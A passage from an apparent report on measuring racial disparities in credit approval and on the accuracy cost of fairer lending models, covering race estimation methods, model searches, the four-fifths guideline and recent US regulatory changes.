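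*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports a study of small-business loans from 2017 to 2019. BISG, which estimates race from surname and location, gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 when researchers estimated race from images. A lender with a tolerance of two points would therefore meet it under BISG but exceed it under the image-based estimate. If the lender relied on BISG, it would leave its model unchanged and keep accuracy that the tolerance should have made it give up.

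Even a few errors in classifying people by race can bias the estimated gap if the errors are related to approval. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, correct the estimate of the gap rather than the classification. Among North Carolina voters, their method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The method assumes that surnames have no link to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known. That assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers reacted to the surname itself.

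### Searching for less discriminatory credit models

US lenders that find a disparity often look for a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this work. Most described removing one feature at a time and retraining. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

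That range is a limit on the loss, and the interviews do not show how much accuracy the chosen models gave up. Some searches may reduce disparity without lowering accuracy, because many different models can be equally accurate for the same task, according to work cited by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. Such a search reduces excess risk but not the accuracy loss that the constraint itself causes.

Lenders' legal precautions make the search harder. Many firms withhold data on race from the people who build models because they fear that using it would count as intentional discrimination. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the disparity. Group-specific cut-offs, which kept the accuracy loss small in the policy projects, raise similar legal problems. Three of those projects compared groups by income, school poverty or age for grade,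 and only the jail project used race.

Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai did measure a loss of accuracy in a study of 2019 mortgage applications, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai later summarised. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and 2 for others. The study measured accuracy against lenders' past decisions, so approving a creditworthy person whom a lender had wrongly refused would count as an error.

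Some of that loss was probably avoidable. The constrained model approved 7,772 more Black applicants, but it also approved 9,068 more applicants of other races, and those extra approvals widened the gap. The optimal fair rule never raises the favoured group's approval rate when the lender can use race in its decisions, though it might when the lender cannot. The study also has only two points on the curve, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell faster near equality.

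### How much loss is acceptable

Black and colleagues found that firms disagreed about how much performance to give up to reduce a disparity. Some modelling teams rejected any alternative model that performed worse. One vendor said modellers would consider a change of 0.000001 in AUC (a measure of how well a score ranks borrowers) meaningful. Another objected that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept the same decline to reduce a disparity.

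Regulators have not specified how much loss is acceptable either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) quotes guidance that sometimes asks for "equally effective" alternatives and sometimes for "approximately equally effective" ones. In cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) suggested alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue, which implies that it considered some loss acceptable.

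*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) considers requiring a fixed minimum reduction in disparity for each point of accuracy lost. A minimum of two points, for example, limits the fairness multiplier λ to 0.5. An aware lender's λ never exceeds 0.5 under demographic parity, so this rule would let the lender tighten the fairness tolerance to full equality along the optimal curve. A blind lender's λ can be larger, so the same rule might stop it before it reaches equality.

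A lender could instead limit its total loss of accuracy. In the uniform-score example, a limit of one point would let it reduce the gap from 0.25 to about 0.026, and a limit of two points would let it close the gap completely.

### Tolerances in use

The best-known US tolerance is the four-fifths guideline, or 80% rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a sign of adverse impact. As a difference between rates, the tolerance depends on how many people are selected:

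| Favoured group's selection rate | Lowest rate for the other group | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.02 |
| 3% | 2.4% | 0.006 |

The guideline's legal standing is weak and may weaken further. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, says it can make binding rules under Title VII, the main such law, only on procedure, records and reporting. It plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and had not issued the rule as of July. Rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

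The CFPB removed disparate impact, meaning unjustified disparities without proof of intent, from its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept this reading of the Act. The change could matter even before courts decide, because Black and colleagues found that lenders tested their models mainly out of concern about regulators' examinations. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision.

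When selection is common, the four-fifths guideline can usually be met before the steepest part of the curve. In the uniform-score example, meeting it leaves a gap of about 0.11 and adds 0.38 points of error, compared with 1.25 points for exact equality. For a programme with few places, the guideline corresponds to a very small α, but accuracy does not necessarily fall steeply, because the original gap is also small. El Salvador's programme aimed for exact equality and lost at most a point of precision.

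Some lenders also test whether a gap is statistically significant, which can be much stricter. With 50,000 applicants in each of two groups and approval rates near 50%, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points would be significant. A large lender that acted on every such gap would be in the high-fairness regime, while a small lender with the same policy might not detect a gap of several points.
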